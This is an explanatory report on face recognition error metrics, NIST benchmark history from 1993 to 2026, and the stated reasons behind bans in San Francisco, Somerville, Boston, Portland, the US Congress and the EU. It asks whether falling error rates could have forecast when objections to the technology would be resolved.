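# Did face recognition accuracy trends predict when objections to its use would be resolved?

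## How face recognition works, how its errors are counted, and what "resolved" can mean

Face recognition software compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to try to identify people on security cameras. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, has publicly tested such software since 2000. Its tests are the field's best-known benchmark, a test with fixed data and scoring that lets anyone compare systems over time. NIST called them the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the agency then split off its tests of face analysis (software that estimates traits such as age without identifying anyone) and renamed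 the recognition tests the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE).

Error rates on those tests have fallen a great deal. Even so, from 2019 a number of cities, states and companies banned or paused uses of the technology, partly because of its errors. Since there are records of both the test scores and the objections, one can ask whether the trend in scores could have predicted when the objections would be resolved. Answering that requires defining some terms, because people use "accuracy" for several different numbers and "resolved" for several different events.

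### From a photograph to a score

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in an image and usually rotates, centres and shrinks it to a square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A feature extractor turns that square into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator compares two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score, which is higher when the templates are more alike.

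The extractor is the most difficult part of the system. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers (tens of millions of them in most publicly available systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*). Developers train it on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. The training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the similarity score when two photographs show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. After enough training, the network produces similar templates for the same face even when it ages, turns or moves into shadow, and very different templates for different people, including people who were not in the training data. The templates mean nothing to a human reader, and each developer uses its own format.

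A similarity score is not a probability, though it is easy to misread as one. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains this and adds that each developer picks its own scale, with some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) lists the scores that four algorithms gave to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failure.

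A similarity score can be interpreted only relative to a match threshold, the score at or above which a system reports a match. The system's owner sets this threshold as a matter of policy.

### One-to-one, one-to-many, and two ways to search

Verification compares two images to check whether they show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. Identification searches a set of stored images, the gallery, for matches to one image, the probe. A gallery of people the police are looking for is called a watchlist.

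The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes three main ways police in England and Wales use identification. In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to approach anyone it flags as a possible match. In retrospective facial recognition, police search after the event, comparing a stored image, typically a still from CCTV or a phone, with photographs of people they have arrested before. Police run more than 25,000 of these searches each month on the UK's Police National Database. In operator-initiated facial recognition, a newer use that only two forces had adopted by December 2025, an officer on the street uses a mobile app to check a person's face against police custody photographs.

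The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that any identification search has two settings, which control how many of the top matches to return and how high a score an image needs to be listed. Grother illustrates the effect of the second setting with a toy list of eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system reports only the top candidate, and it would have reported no match if no candidate had reached 3.0. Grother calls this "lights out" identification because the system's answer stands without human review. In an investigative search, the threshold is zero and all eight candidates go to a human reviewer in ranked order.

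An investigative search always gives the reviewer a list of the most similar people, even if the police have never photographed the person in the probe. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) points out that a bad photograph produces low scores just as a different face does, so a low score does not rule a candidate out.

The choice of mode depends largely on staffing. A detective with one image from a robbery can look through fifty faces, but a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day doesn't have the staff to do that for each one. Grother and colleagues calculate that if the office's reviewers can handle ten cases an hour, it might choose a threshold at which 2.4% of searches raise a false alarm. That makes 240 cases a day, or ten an hour around the clock. Live facial recognition also needs a threshold, because far more faces go by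 than anyone could review.

### Counting the errors

Face recognition software can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. Testers count each error separately for each task, which gives four error rates.

| | Verification | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link | False match rate (FMR): the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts | False positive identification rate (FPIR): the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match |
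| Missed link | False non-match rate (FNMR): the share of same-person pairs that the system misses | False negative identification rate (FNIR): the share of searches for people in the gallery that miss them |

FPIR is calculated only from searches for people who are absent from the gallery, and FNIR only from searches for people who are present, so neither gives the chance that a particular reported match is wrong. Calculating that chance also requires knowing how many of the people searched for are in the gallery.

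Grother and colleagues write FNIR as a function of the gallery size N, the number of ranks R that a reviewer will look at, and the threshold T. A search counts as a miss if the right person falls outside the top R places or scores below T. For investigative use T is zero, and the usual figure is FNIR(N, 1, 0), the share of searches that fail to put the right person first. At that setting FPIR is always 100%, because every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns wrong people. A very low FNIR from an investigative test therefore does not measure how often the system makes false matches.

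An invented test of twenty searches of one gallery shows what the threshold does. Ten searches are for people who are in the gallery, and their own photographs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.37. The other ten are for people who are not in it, and the highest-scoring strangers in those searches get 0.71, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.15. Every row below uses the same software.

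| Match threshold | Misses (FNIR) | False matches (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold eliminates both false matches and misses, because some strangers score higher than some true matches. Raising the threshold protects people who are not in the gallery from false matches, but the system then misses more suspects. An operator can therefore truthfully report very few false matches, or very few misses, just by moving the threshold, without improving the algorithm.

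A better algorithm separates the two sets of scores more clearly. Suppose a new version adds 0.15 to the scores of the five weakest true matches and leaves the strangers' scores unchanged. At a threshold of 0.75, the misses drop from five to two, and there are still no false matches. Testers therefore track progress by holding one error rate fixed and measuring the other. Grother, for example, charts one developer's FNMR from 2017 to 2026 with FMR fixed at one in a million.

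Gallery size complicates things further. In the simplest design a search of N photographs is just N separate verifications, and Grother and colleagues give the consequence, which in the terms used here is

FPIR(N, T) = 1 − (1 − FMR(T))^N,

or roughly N times FMR while the result is small. With a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 10,000 people produces a false match in about 1% of searches for people who are not in it. A gallery of 12 million produces one practically every time. The owner of a large gallery needs a much stricter threshold to get the same FPIR, though some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery to offset this.

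Even "one search" has to be defined. In NIST's test on video, the software may lose track of a walking person and pick them up again, and so run several searches on the same person. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) gives the example of a woman, Marcia, whom the software finds three times in one clip. Two searches rank someone else, Mary, first. The third ranks Marcia first with a score of 4.498, above a threshold of 4.0. NIST scores the whole clip as a success, which is a reasonable convention but not the only possible one.

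Who is harmed by an error depends on the use. If an entry gate fails to recognise an employee, the employee has to try again. If a police search misses a guilty person, the public is harmed and that person benefits. False matches in live surveillance harm bystanders, and NIST mentions eviction from a shop or stadium and wrongful detention as possible results. False matches may also affect some groups more than others. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, but similarity scores between different people may be higher in one group than in another, so error rates can differ by race, sex or age. NIST calls such a gap a demographic differential.

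### What a forecast would need

A forecast of when an objection will be resolved consists of a measured trend, an event to predict, and a supposed link between them.

If an error rate halves every h years, it will take h × log₂(E₀/E*) years to fall from today's level E₀ to a target level E*. For example, an error rate of 4% that halves every two years would reach a target of 0.5% after three halvings, or six years. A two-year halving time is plausible, since the Federation of American Scientists reports error rates roughly halving every two years in some tests of cooperative subjects.

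The difficulty is E*, because someone must have named a target, and that target must refer to the quantity the trend tracks. A person worried about wrongful arrest is concerned with false matches on poor camera stills that remain after a detective has looked at the result, while the benchmark series may measure misses on good mugshots. For some objections there is probably no E*. Someone who objects to the police being able to follow anybody by their face has no reason to object less when the software stops making mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists traces the harms of face recognition both to technical errors and to the way people use the systems, and it treats mass surveillance as a separate concern. If that is right, any claim that a falling error rate will settle an objection needs its own evidence.

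"Resolved" can mean that the measured fault is fixed, so the error rate is now below the level people complained about. It can mean that the restriction is lifted, because a legislature repeals a ban, a pause runs out or a company starts selling the technology again. Or it can mean that the people who asked for the restriction are satisfied and no longer want it.

These need not be stages of one process. A city can keep a ban after the fault that prompted it is fixed, or lift a ban on software that is as faulty as ever if the city's priorities have changed. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, a 1980s sociology paper by Pinch and Bijker, calls the end of a dispute over a technology "closure". A later discussion, *The Social Construction of Technology*, describes two ways to reach closure without changing the design. Somebody can declare that no problem remains, or people can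 redefine the problem so that it no longer troubles them. An accuracy trend would not predict either, though both would look like resolution to anyone watching only the politics.

Some rules deliberately link these senses of "resolved". An accuracy condition is a rule or promise that allows use only once a system reaches a stated or implied level of accuracy, so fixing the fault is supposed to lift the restriction. The forecast is most likely to be right where such a condition exists, and the condition may even specify E*. Elsewhere, each sense has to be checked separately, as this report does, because each depends on different evidence. Test results can show whether a fault is fixed, and a restriction normally ends on a recorded date. Satisfaction is harder to date and mostly has to be inferred from what the objectors later said and asked for.

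## What the bans and pauses objected to

Legislators who restrict face recognition usually put their reasons in writing. American city ordinances open with findings or "whereas" clauses, European laws with numbered recitals, and sponsors of bills in Congress issue press releases. These documents are imperfect evidence of motive, since a drafter may include a reason to win votes and omit the one that matters most to her. But they are dated, so they show what people asked for at the time.

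The reasons for the bans and pauses fall into five kinds: errors, errors that affect some groups more than others, misuse by officers, surveillance even when it works as intended, and a lack of law or public consent. Better software would affect each differently.

### What an accuracy gain could answer

Some people object that the software names the wrong person or misses the right one. Better accuracy addresses this objection directly, provided it reduces the kind of error they object to in the setting where it concerns them.

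Greater accuracy can reduce the harm from unequal errors without reducing the inequality. Suppose a system's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, and a new version cuts both rates tenfold. People in the worse-off group now run a tenth of the risk, which helps if the objection was to the number of wrongful matches. It doesn't help if the objection was to the inequality itself, because the ratio is still 100 to one.

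Misuse by police officers includes looking up a former partner, breaking department rules to identify people at a demonstration, and treating a possible match as proof. More accurate software reduces the harm from treating a match as proof, because the match is right more often. It does not prevent the other two kinds of misuse, and it probably makes those searches more successful.

For people who object to surveillance even when it works as intended, higher accuracy makes the problem worse. If a city has cameras at ten points along someone's daily walk, and the software recognises her at each one with probability 0.1, it logs about one sighting a day. At a probability of 0.9, it logs about nine, enough to reconstruct her walk. The fall in her false negative identification rate from 90% to 10% would be an excellent benchmark result, but it also allows the tracking she feared.

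Finally, some people object that police adopted the technology without a statute authorising it or without asking the public. Only a legislature or a public decision can address these objections, and test scores are relevant only if legislators write them into the law.

These categories can overlap. Using face recognition against protesters is misuse if the rules forbid it and intended surveillance if the agency wants it done. Here it counts as surveillance unless the complaint is that someone broke a rule.

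### San Francisco and Somerville, 2019

San Francisco was the first American city to bar its own departments from using face recognition. Its Board of Supervisors voted for the ban on 14 May 2019, as part of a wider law on surveillance equipment. In the bill, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology*, the supervisors found that the technology's danger to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". They also found that the technology would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) quoted the same finding on the day of the vote.

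None of the board's seven general findings is about error rates. The closest is the phrase "purported benefits", which may reflect doubts about performance. The findings also mention "racial injustice", but the finding just before that is about governments using surveillance "to intimidate and oppress certain communities". They could do that with software that made no mistakes, so "racial injustice" need not refer to unequal errors.

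Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the rethink behind the city's law to an error by a number plate camera, not a face recognition system. Police stopped and falsely arrested a driver, Denise Green, after the camera misread her plate.

The law's structure is more telling than its findings. For other surveillance equipment, such as number-plate readers and gunshot detectors, a department can submit a policy for approval. The board undertakes to approve it only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil liberties, and the use has no disparate impact on any community. More accurate face recognition might have had a better chance of passing that test, but the clause on face recognition applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter. It makes it unlawful for any department to obtain, retain, access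 or use the technology. The clause has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban, although the drafters plainly knew how to write a conditional permission, having written one for nearly all other surveillance equipment.

Much of the campaign for San Francisco's law was about consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *San Francisco*, an appeal published before the vote, that residents "deserve to have a voice" in what their city's departments acquire. The coalition behind the law praised the supervisors for democratic oversight, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. Catherine Stefani, the only supervisor to vote against the law, said the amendments had not met her concerns about public safety.

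Somerville, a small city next to Boston, passed a ban the same year and said more about accuracy. The opening clause of City of Somerville's *Ordinance* (2019) describes the broad use of face surveillance in public as "the functional equivalent of requiring every person to carry and display" photo identification at all times. The ordinance then objects that the software is "far less accurate" for women, young people and people of colour, which exposes them to harmful false matches, and that many of the databases are also racially biased. Better software could correct the inaccuracy, but it would not change whose photographs the police hold, and it would make the comparison with a compulsory identity card more apt.

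### Boston and Portland, 2020

In the ordinance text that accompanies Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), the council's main reason is that face surveillance is "less accurate for African American and AAPI faces" (AAPI means Asian American and Pacific Islander). The council feared that this bias would harm communities that already face more surveillance and harassment. It also objected to governments' "unprecedented use of surveillance tools" during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments needed the public's trust. The committee chair, Lydia Edwards, recommended the ordinance as protection against the technology's "unreliable and discriminatory tendencies".

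The committee learned that the Boston Police Department did not use face recognition because it was "not reliable" and fell short of the department's standards. At the hearing on 9 June 2020, William Gross, the police commissioner, testified that he had no interest in the technology until it was 100% accurate, and that as a Black man he could be misidentified too.

Gross was the only person in the Boston debate to name a number. Taken literally, his condition requires an error rate of zero, which a rate that halves every two years never reaches. He presumably meant something looser, but a forecaster would have had to guess what. The council did not write his condition into the ordinance, which took effect at once and has no clause for review or expiry. At a working session, police representatives asked only to keep BriefCam, a video-search product whose licence let them switch off its face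 recognition functions.

The ordinance's supporters gave broader reasons than its text did. Ricardo Arroyo, one of its two sponsors, told reporters that the technology had an obvious racial bias and "sort of a chilling effect on civil liberties" at a time of mass protests, according to GBH's *Boston lawmakers vote to ban use of facial recognition technology* (2020). His co-sponsor, Michelle Wu, called it racially discriminatory and a threat to privacy in a statement that the ACLU of Massachusetts published. *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston* (Crockford and Falcon-Morano, 2020), the ACLU's testimony, described "a dystopian, biased, anti-democratic technology", and of those adjectives only "biased" relates to error rates.

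GBH backed Arroyo's point about accuracy by citing an error rate of up to 35% on darker-skinned women. That figure comes from *Gender Shades*, a study of programs that classify people by gender and do not match faces. Defenders of face recognition have rightly complained about this confusion for years, because a falling error rate in matching can neither confirm nor refute a claim about gender classification. The confusion matters less in Boston than it might elsewhere, because the council defined face surveillance to include software that captures information about a person from their face, so the ban also covers face analysis. San Francisco's definition covers only software that helps to identify or verify someone.

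In September 2020, Portland, Oregon passed two ordinances on face recognition, one for city agencies and one for private companies in places open to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that favours such bans, reported in *Portland City Council Votes to Ban Facial Recognition* (2020) that both cited biases against Black people, women and older people. But the first finding in the ordinance on private companies, City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*, is that people should enjoy public places with "a reasonable assumption of anonymity and personal privacy".

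The council knew that accuracy was improving when it banned the technology. The purpose clause in the city code, City of Portland's *34.10.010 Purpose*, acknowledges that the technology continues to improve, but cites "wide ranges in accuracy" and error rates that differ by race and gender in vendor testing. The complaint about wide ranges also concerns differences between products, which steady improvement in the best algorithm does not resolve, because a shop can still buy an inaccurate one.

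Unlike San Francisco and Boston, Portland set a condition for ending its private-sector ban. It resolved to keep the prohibitions "until the City adopts or revises an appropriate model for the regulation" of the technology. Meeting that condition takes lawmaking, and the city itself decides whether a model is appropriate. Such a model might well include accuracy standards, but Portland did not commit to any.

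### The federal moratorium bill

The federal bill is the only measure here that includes accuracy in its terms for lifting a ban. Members of Congress announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in June 2020. Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (2020) presented it as a response to reports of dealings between police and face recognition companies. It followed pauses by technology firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, which had said they wanted Congress to legislate. The bill did not pass in that session. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, as Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* reported, and again in 2023.

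The 2023 text, U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (2023), would make it unlawful for federal agencies to acquire or use biometric surveillance systems. It would also withhold certain police grants from states and cities without a similar ban. The exception is for uses that a later Act of Congress explicitly authorises, and that Act would have to describe five things "with particularity":

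- who may use the system, for what purposes, and which uses remain prohibited;
- rules for keeping, sharing and auditing the information;
- audits of accuracy, "standards for minimum accuracy rates", and accuracy rates by gender, skin colour and age;
- protections for due process, privacy, free speech and equality;
- mechanisms to enforce all this.

The list covers all five kinds of objection. An earlier Massachusetts bill, from the 2019–20 session, contains almost the same list.

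The bill's conditions support only a weak forecast of when the moratorium would end. All of them must be met, so even if each had its own date, the moratorium could end no earlier than the latest one, and the accuracy trend would at best give a lower bound. Calculating that bound requires an accuracy threshold, which the bill leaves to a future Congress. That Congress could also ignore the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The bill does state that nothing in it stops NIST from testing the systems, so accuracy measurements could continue.

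On 25 September 2026 the sponsors reintroduced the bill. Senator Edward Markey's release (Targeted News Service, 2026) announced legislation to "halt" government use. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a broader moratorium that still depends on explicit authorisation by Congress. *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (IANS, 2026) reports that the sponsors were reacting to a mobile face recognition app used by immigration and border agents. Markey said such technologies "have become tools of authoritarianism", and Representative Pramila Jayapal complained of a "constant, nonconsensual state of surveillance".

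The sponsors also still objected to the technology's inaccuracy. Representative Rashida Tlaib called it racist for misidentifying Black, Brown and Asian residents as suspects. The sponsors repeated that people in these groups could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be wrongly identified. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, traces the figure to a December 2019 NIST study, which found that false positive rates in one-to-one matching were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces, depending on the algorithm. The sponsors were therefore citing the upper end of a range that was nearly seven years old, and any changes in the algorithms since then had not changed their argument.

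### The European prohibition

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. Article 5 also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. According to Mills, these prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025.

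The legislators explained the police rule in recital 32. They first objected that live identification intrudes on the private life of a large part of the population, makes people feel constantly watched, and may deter them from assembling. They then objected that technical errors can produce biased results, which matter most for age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability. They also worried that officers act on live matches at once and have little chance to check them.

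Accuracy was therefore one of the reasons, but it doesn't seem to have been the main one. The exceptions depend on what the police are looking for. The Act lets them search a crowd for a missing child but not for a shoplifter, though the software is equally accurate in both cases. Legislators do tolerate more errors when more is at stake, so errors may well have influenced the exceptions. But if errors were the main concern, the article would probably set a performance threshold, and it does not. The Act also regulates retrospective searches as high-risk rather than banning them, even though the images are often worse.

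### The reasons side by side

The table sorts the five instruments by their reasons. A dash marks a reason that is absent or marginal.

| Instrument | Errors | Unequal errors | Misuse by officers | Surveillance that works | Law or consent | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | – | Only as "racial injustice" | Past abuses of surveillance | Main reason | Yes | None |
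| Boston, 2020 | Yes | Main reason | – | Briefly; more from its supporters | Public trust | None |
| Portland private-use ban, 2020 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, as loss of anonymity | Yes | City adopts a model of regulation |
| US federal bill, 2023 text and sponsors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act of Congress on five subjects, one of them accuracy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | – | Main reason | Yes | None; exceptions by purpose |

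This sorting involves judgement, and another reader might classify a cell or two differently. Many cells would have to change before any row rested on errors alone. Boston comes closest, but it set no condition that better software could meet.

### Whether the critics changed their argument

One account of this debate, which suits defenders of the technology, is that critics changed their objection. They first argued that face recognition did not work, especially on dark-skinned people, and when error rates fell, they said they had opposed surveillance all along. If this account is right, the accuracy trend correctly predicted the end of the original objection, and nobody could have been expected to foresee the later one. If it is wrong, critics were already raising the surveillance objection at the start, and forecasters could have read it then.

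The dated statements mostly count against the idea that accuracy trends predicted when objections would be resolved. Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle of Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up* in October 2016. They complained that police did little to check the accuracy of their systems and that errors would probably fall hardest on African Americans. They also argued that live scanning would change the nature of public space, and they reported that about half of American adults were already in a face database that police could search. In 2018 Hartzog, a law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, called for an outright ban in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They feared, among other harms, the perfect enforcement of every law and the loss of the ordinary obscurity that people have in a crowd. Both harms get worse as the software gets better.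 San Francisco's findings, which do not mention error rates, and Somerville's identity-card clause both date from 2019.

The ACLU made both arguments within a few months. In May 2018 it asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments, arguing that people should be free to walk down the street without the government watching them. In July it ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and publicised 28 false matches. The false matches made a better headline than the argument about public space and got much more attention, which may be where the claim that critics moved the goalposts comes from.

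NIST's tests had already recorded large accuracy gains between 2014 and 2018, so a statement from 2018 or 2019 may itself be a reaction to better software. That would leave *The Perpetual Line-Up*, from 2016, as the only clear early source quoted here, and it proposed regulation, including accuracy testing, where later critics wanted a ban. Better software could therefore help explain why the demand hardened. It explains the critics' reasons less convincingly, since the 2016 report had already raised the worry about tracking people in public.

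Some people did treat accuracy as the main problem, which supports the other side. The chair of the Boston committee justified the ordinance by saying the technology was unreliable and discriminatory, and the city's police commissioner said better accuracy would change his mind. Axon, which makes police body cameras, and the state of Virginia both tied the use of face recognition to how well it performed. *Boston Bans Use of Facial Recognition Technology by City Departments*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Sales & Integration*, concluded that the public would remain wary until the technology proved "more accurate and bias-free". This is the kind of forecast this report examines, and it was a reasonable reading of what Boston's councillors had just voted for.

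Some opponents changed their emphasis, but they did not abandon the accuracy argument. In September 2025 Markey and two other senators asked the immigration agency ICE to stop using its face recognition app. In *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App* (Office of Sen. Edward J. Markey, 2025), they objected that the technology was often biased and inaccurate, and that it threatened privacy and free speech "even when accurate". The last phrase seems to respond to arguments based on benchmark scores. Yet a year later the sponsors of the moratorium were still citing misidentification, and Mills reports that the ACLU filed two wrongful arrest suits in 2026, both over incorrect matches.

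People probably supported the restrictions for different reasons, and the accuracy argument was the one that could persuade someone who didn't object to surveillance itself. In June 2020, Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, and the ACLU of Massachusetts agreed that the city should not be using face recognition. Gross was waiting for a better product, while Jarmanning (2020) quoted Kade Crockford of the ACLU on the danger of waking up one day "in a dystopian surveillance state". An accuracy trend could have helped a forecaster estimate when Gross might drop his objection, but not when Crockford might.

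## The accuracy record from 1993 to 2026 and how well it could be extrapolated

Of the objections raised in 2019 and 2020, the one from William Gross, Boston's police commissioner, was probably the easiest to forecast a resolution for, because the US government had been measuring how quickly face recognition improved since 1993. That record is long enough to test such a forecast by extending the trend from the figures available in 2010, or in 2019 when the bans began, and comparing the result with what NIST measured later.

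### How NIST runs its tests

Developers submit finished software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers and counts the errors it makes on photographs the developers never see. According to *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Experimental Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2009), the test server for the 2006 round had no internet connection, and nobody in the developers' practice images appeared in the test images. Developers therefore could not raise their scores by training on the test images, a common problem with public benchmarks.

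The 2018 round worked much the same way. According to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), developers sent compiled programs that ran behind a standard interface, so NIST could measure what an algorithm did without learning how it worked. Entry was free and open to organisations worldwide. The tests use stored photographs instead of live subjects, so every algorithm processes the same images.

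NIST used to hold a round every three to five years. Since February 2017 it has run the verification test continuously, and a developer may submit a new version every four months. NIST (2017) says it updates its report on that test as it receives new algorithms and adds datasets. This makes the figures more current, but anyone drawing a trend line has to check that the images did not change between editions.

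The most trustworthy parts of the record are the tests that NIST repeated with newer software. It used one set of visa photographs in 2002, 2006 and 2010, and in 2018 it exactly repeated its 2013 mugshot test. The photographs stayed the same, so any drop in errors between rounds must have come from better software.

### Verification from 1993 to 2010

*Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) collected the best verification results from five milestones. Each figure in the table is a false non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

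| Year | Misses | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% | Laboratory portraits from FERET, the first US government face recognition programme |
| 1997 | 54% | The same portraits |
| 2002 | 20% | Visa photographs from the State Department |
| 2006 | 2.6% | The same visa photographs |
| 2006 | 1% | New high-resolution portraits from the University of Notre Dame |
| 2010 | 0.3% | The same visa photographs as in 2002 |

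Researchers reconstructed the 1993 figure later by running an early algorithm on the FERET portraits. The algorithm worked only if they supplied the positions of the eyes. By 1997 a fully automatic program from the University of Southern California missed about a third fewer pairs.

The visa photographs provide the strongest evidence in the table, because NIST measured a 67-fold fall in misses on the same images over eight years. The photographs are small and heavily compressed, with about 75 pixels between the eyes. They also cover a narrow population, since nearly everyone in them was born in Mexico.

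NIST researchers put the overall gain at three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, in both the 2010 evaluation and *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011). The error rate fell from 79% to 0.3%, which is a 263-fold drop, or about two and a half orders. They were presumably rounding, but a forecaster who took the phrase literally would have expected later errors to fall faster than the figures justified.

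The government also set one explicit accuracy target in these years. According to NIST, the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a development project that ran from May 2004 to March 2006, aimed to cut the 2002 error rate to a tenth. That meant missing no more than 2% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) reported that the best algorithms had beaten the target with a miss rate of 1%.

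They had beaten it on the Notre Dame portraits, which show 336 people under controlled lighting with about 400 pixels between the eyes. On the visa photographs behind the original 20%, Toshiba's algorithm had the lowest error rate, 2.6%, and the next four were near 5%. Phillips and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone had improved results by a factor of four to six. The rest of the improvement came from sharper images and steadier lighting. A visa office can reduce errors by taking better photographs, but a detective working from CCTV footage can't.

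In Government Executive's *Picture This* (2007), Jeremy Grant, an analyst at the Stanford Washington Research Group, called the old rate of one error in five "a carnival trick, not a security solution". Grant and others thought the new error rate of 1% made face recognition a legitimate security tool, so their standard was met twelve years before San Francisco passed its ban. But Grant was advising on identity products and had no stake in the civil liberties argument, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone else was satisfied.

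### Identification from 2010 to 2018

Police mostly search galleries, so the identification record is more relevant to the bans than the verification record. The identification record starts later, because NIST first measured searches directly in its 2010 evaluation. Before that, NIST simulated searches by running many separate verifications.

The 2010 gallery held mugshots of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm, from NEC, ranked the right person first in 92.3% of searches. The right person was among the top fifty candidates in 97% of searches. The hit rate fell to 85% when the match threshold was strict enough that only one search in ten produced a false candidate, and at that threshold another company's algorithm came first.

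Progress over the next three years was slow. In October 2013 NEC's best algorithm missed 4.1% of searches in a gallery of the same size. Grother and colleagues estimated that NEC had improved by about 30% since 2010 and the other active developers by around 10%. NIST also found that a tenfold larger gallery raised misses by a factor of only about 1.2.

The 2010 failure rate is uncertain. A 30% cut that ends at 4.1% implies a starting rate of about 5.9%, not 7.7%, and the trade magazine Machine Design reported 5%. NIST may have selected the searches differently when it compared the two rounds. Any forecast that starts in 2010 can vary by up to a factor of 1.5 depending on which figure is used.

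When NIST repeated the 2013 test exactly in June 2018, Microsoft's algorithm missed 0.23% of searches, about an eighteenth of the 2013 rate. By then, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013. Errors fell because developers had replaced their older techniques with convolutional neural networks, a type of neural network suited to images. Grother and colleagues called this change a revolution and the progress from 2010 to 2013 evolution.

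The same report contains much worse figures for that year's best software, because NIST also ran tests with a newer, harder set of mugshots, a gallery of 12 million people, and a threshold that allowed a false match in only one search in a thousand.

| Identification test, June 2018 | Best miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1.6 million people, 2013 images, right person ranked first | 0.23% |
| 1.6 million people, 2013 images, FPIR of 0.1% | 1.6% |
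| 12 million people, newer images, right person ranked first | 0.45% |
| 12 million people, newer images, FPIR of 0.1% | 10.7% |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is nearly fifty times the smallest. In 2019, someone could have quoted the first row to show that face recognition was almost perfect, or the last row to show the opposite.

### The continuing tests, 2019 to 2026

Error rates kept falling after the bans began. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from NIST's results that between 2020 and 2025 the error rate fell fivefold for mugshot searches and threefold for verification with good frontal photographs. By early 2025 the best identification algorithm missed 0.05% of searches in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%. The best verification algorithm missed 0.13% of pairs at a false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

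These figures come from favourable conditions. NIST (2020) attributed the low error rates in its mugshot tests to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken by an attendant.

The pace of improvement also varied. A February 2023 round of NIST testing brought only incremental gains, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, with Idemia correctly matching 99.88% of faces in the 12-million mugshot category. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it suggests that some of the harder tests still had plenty of room for improvement in August 2026.

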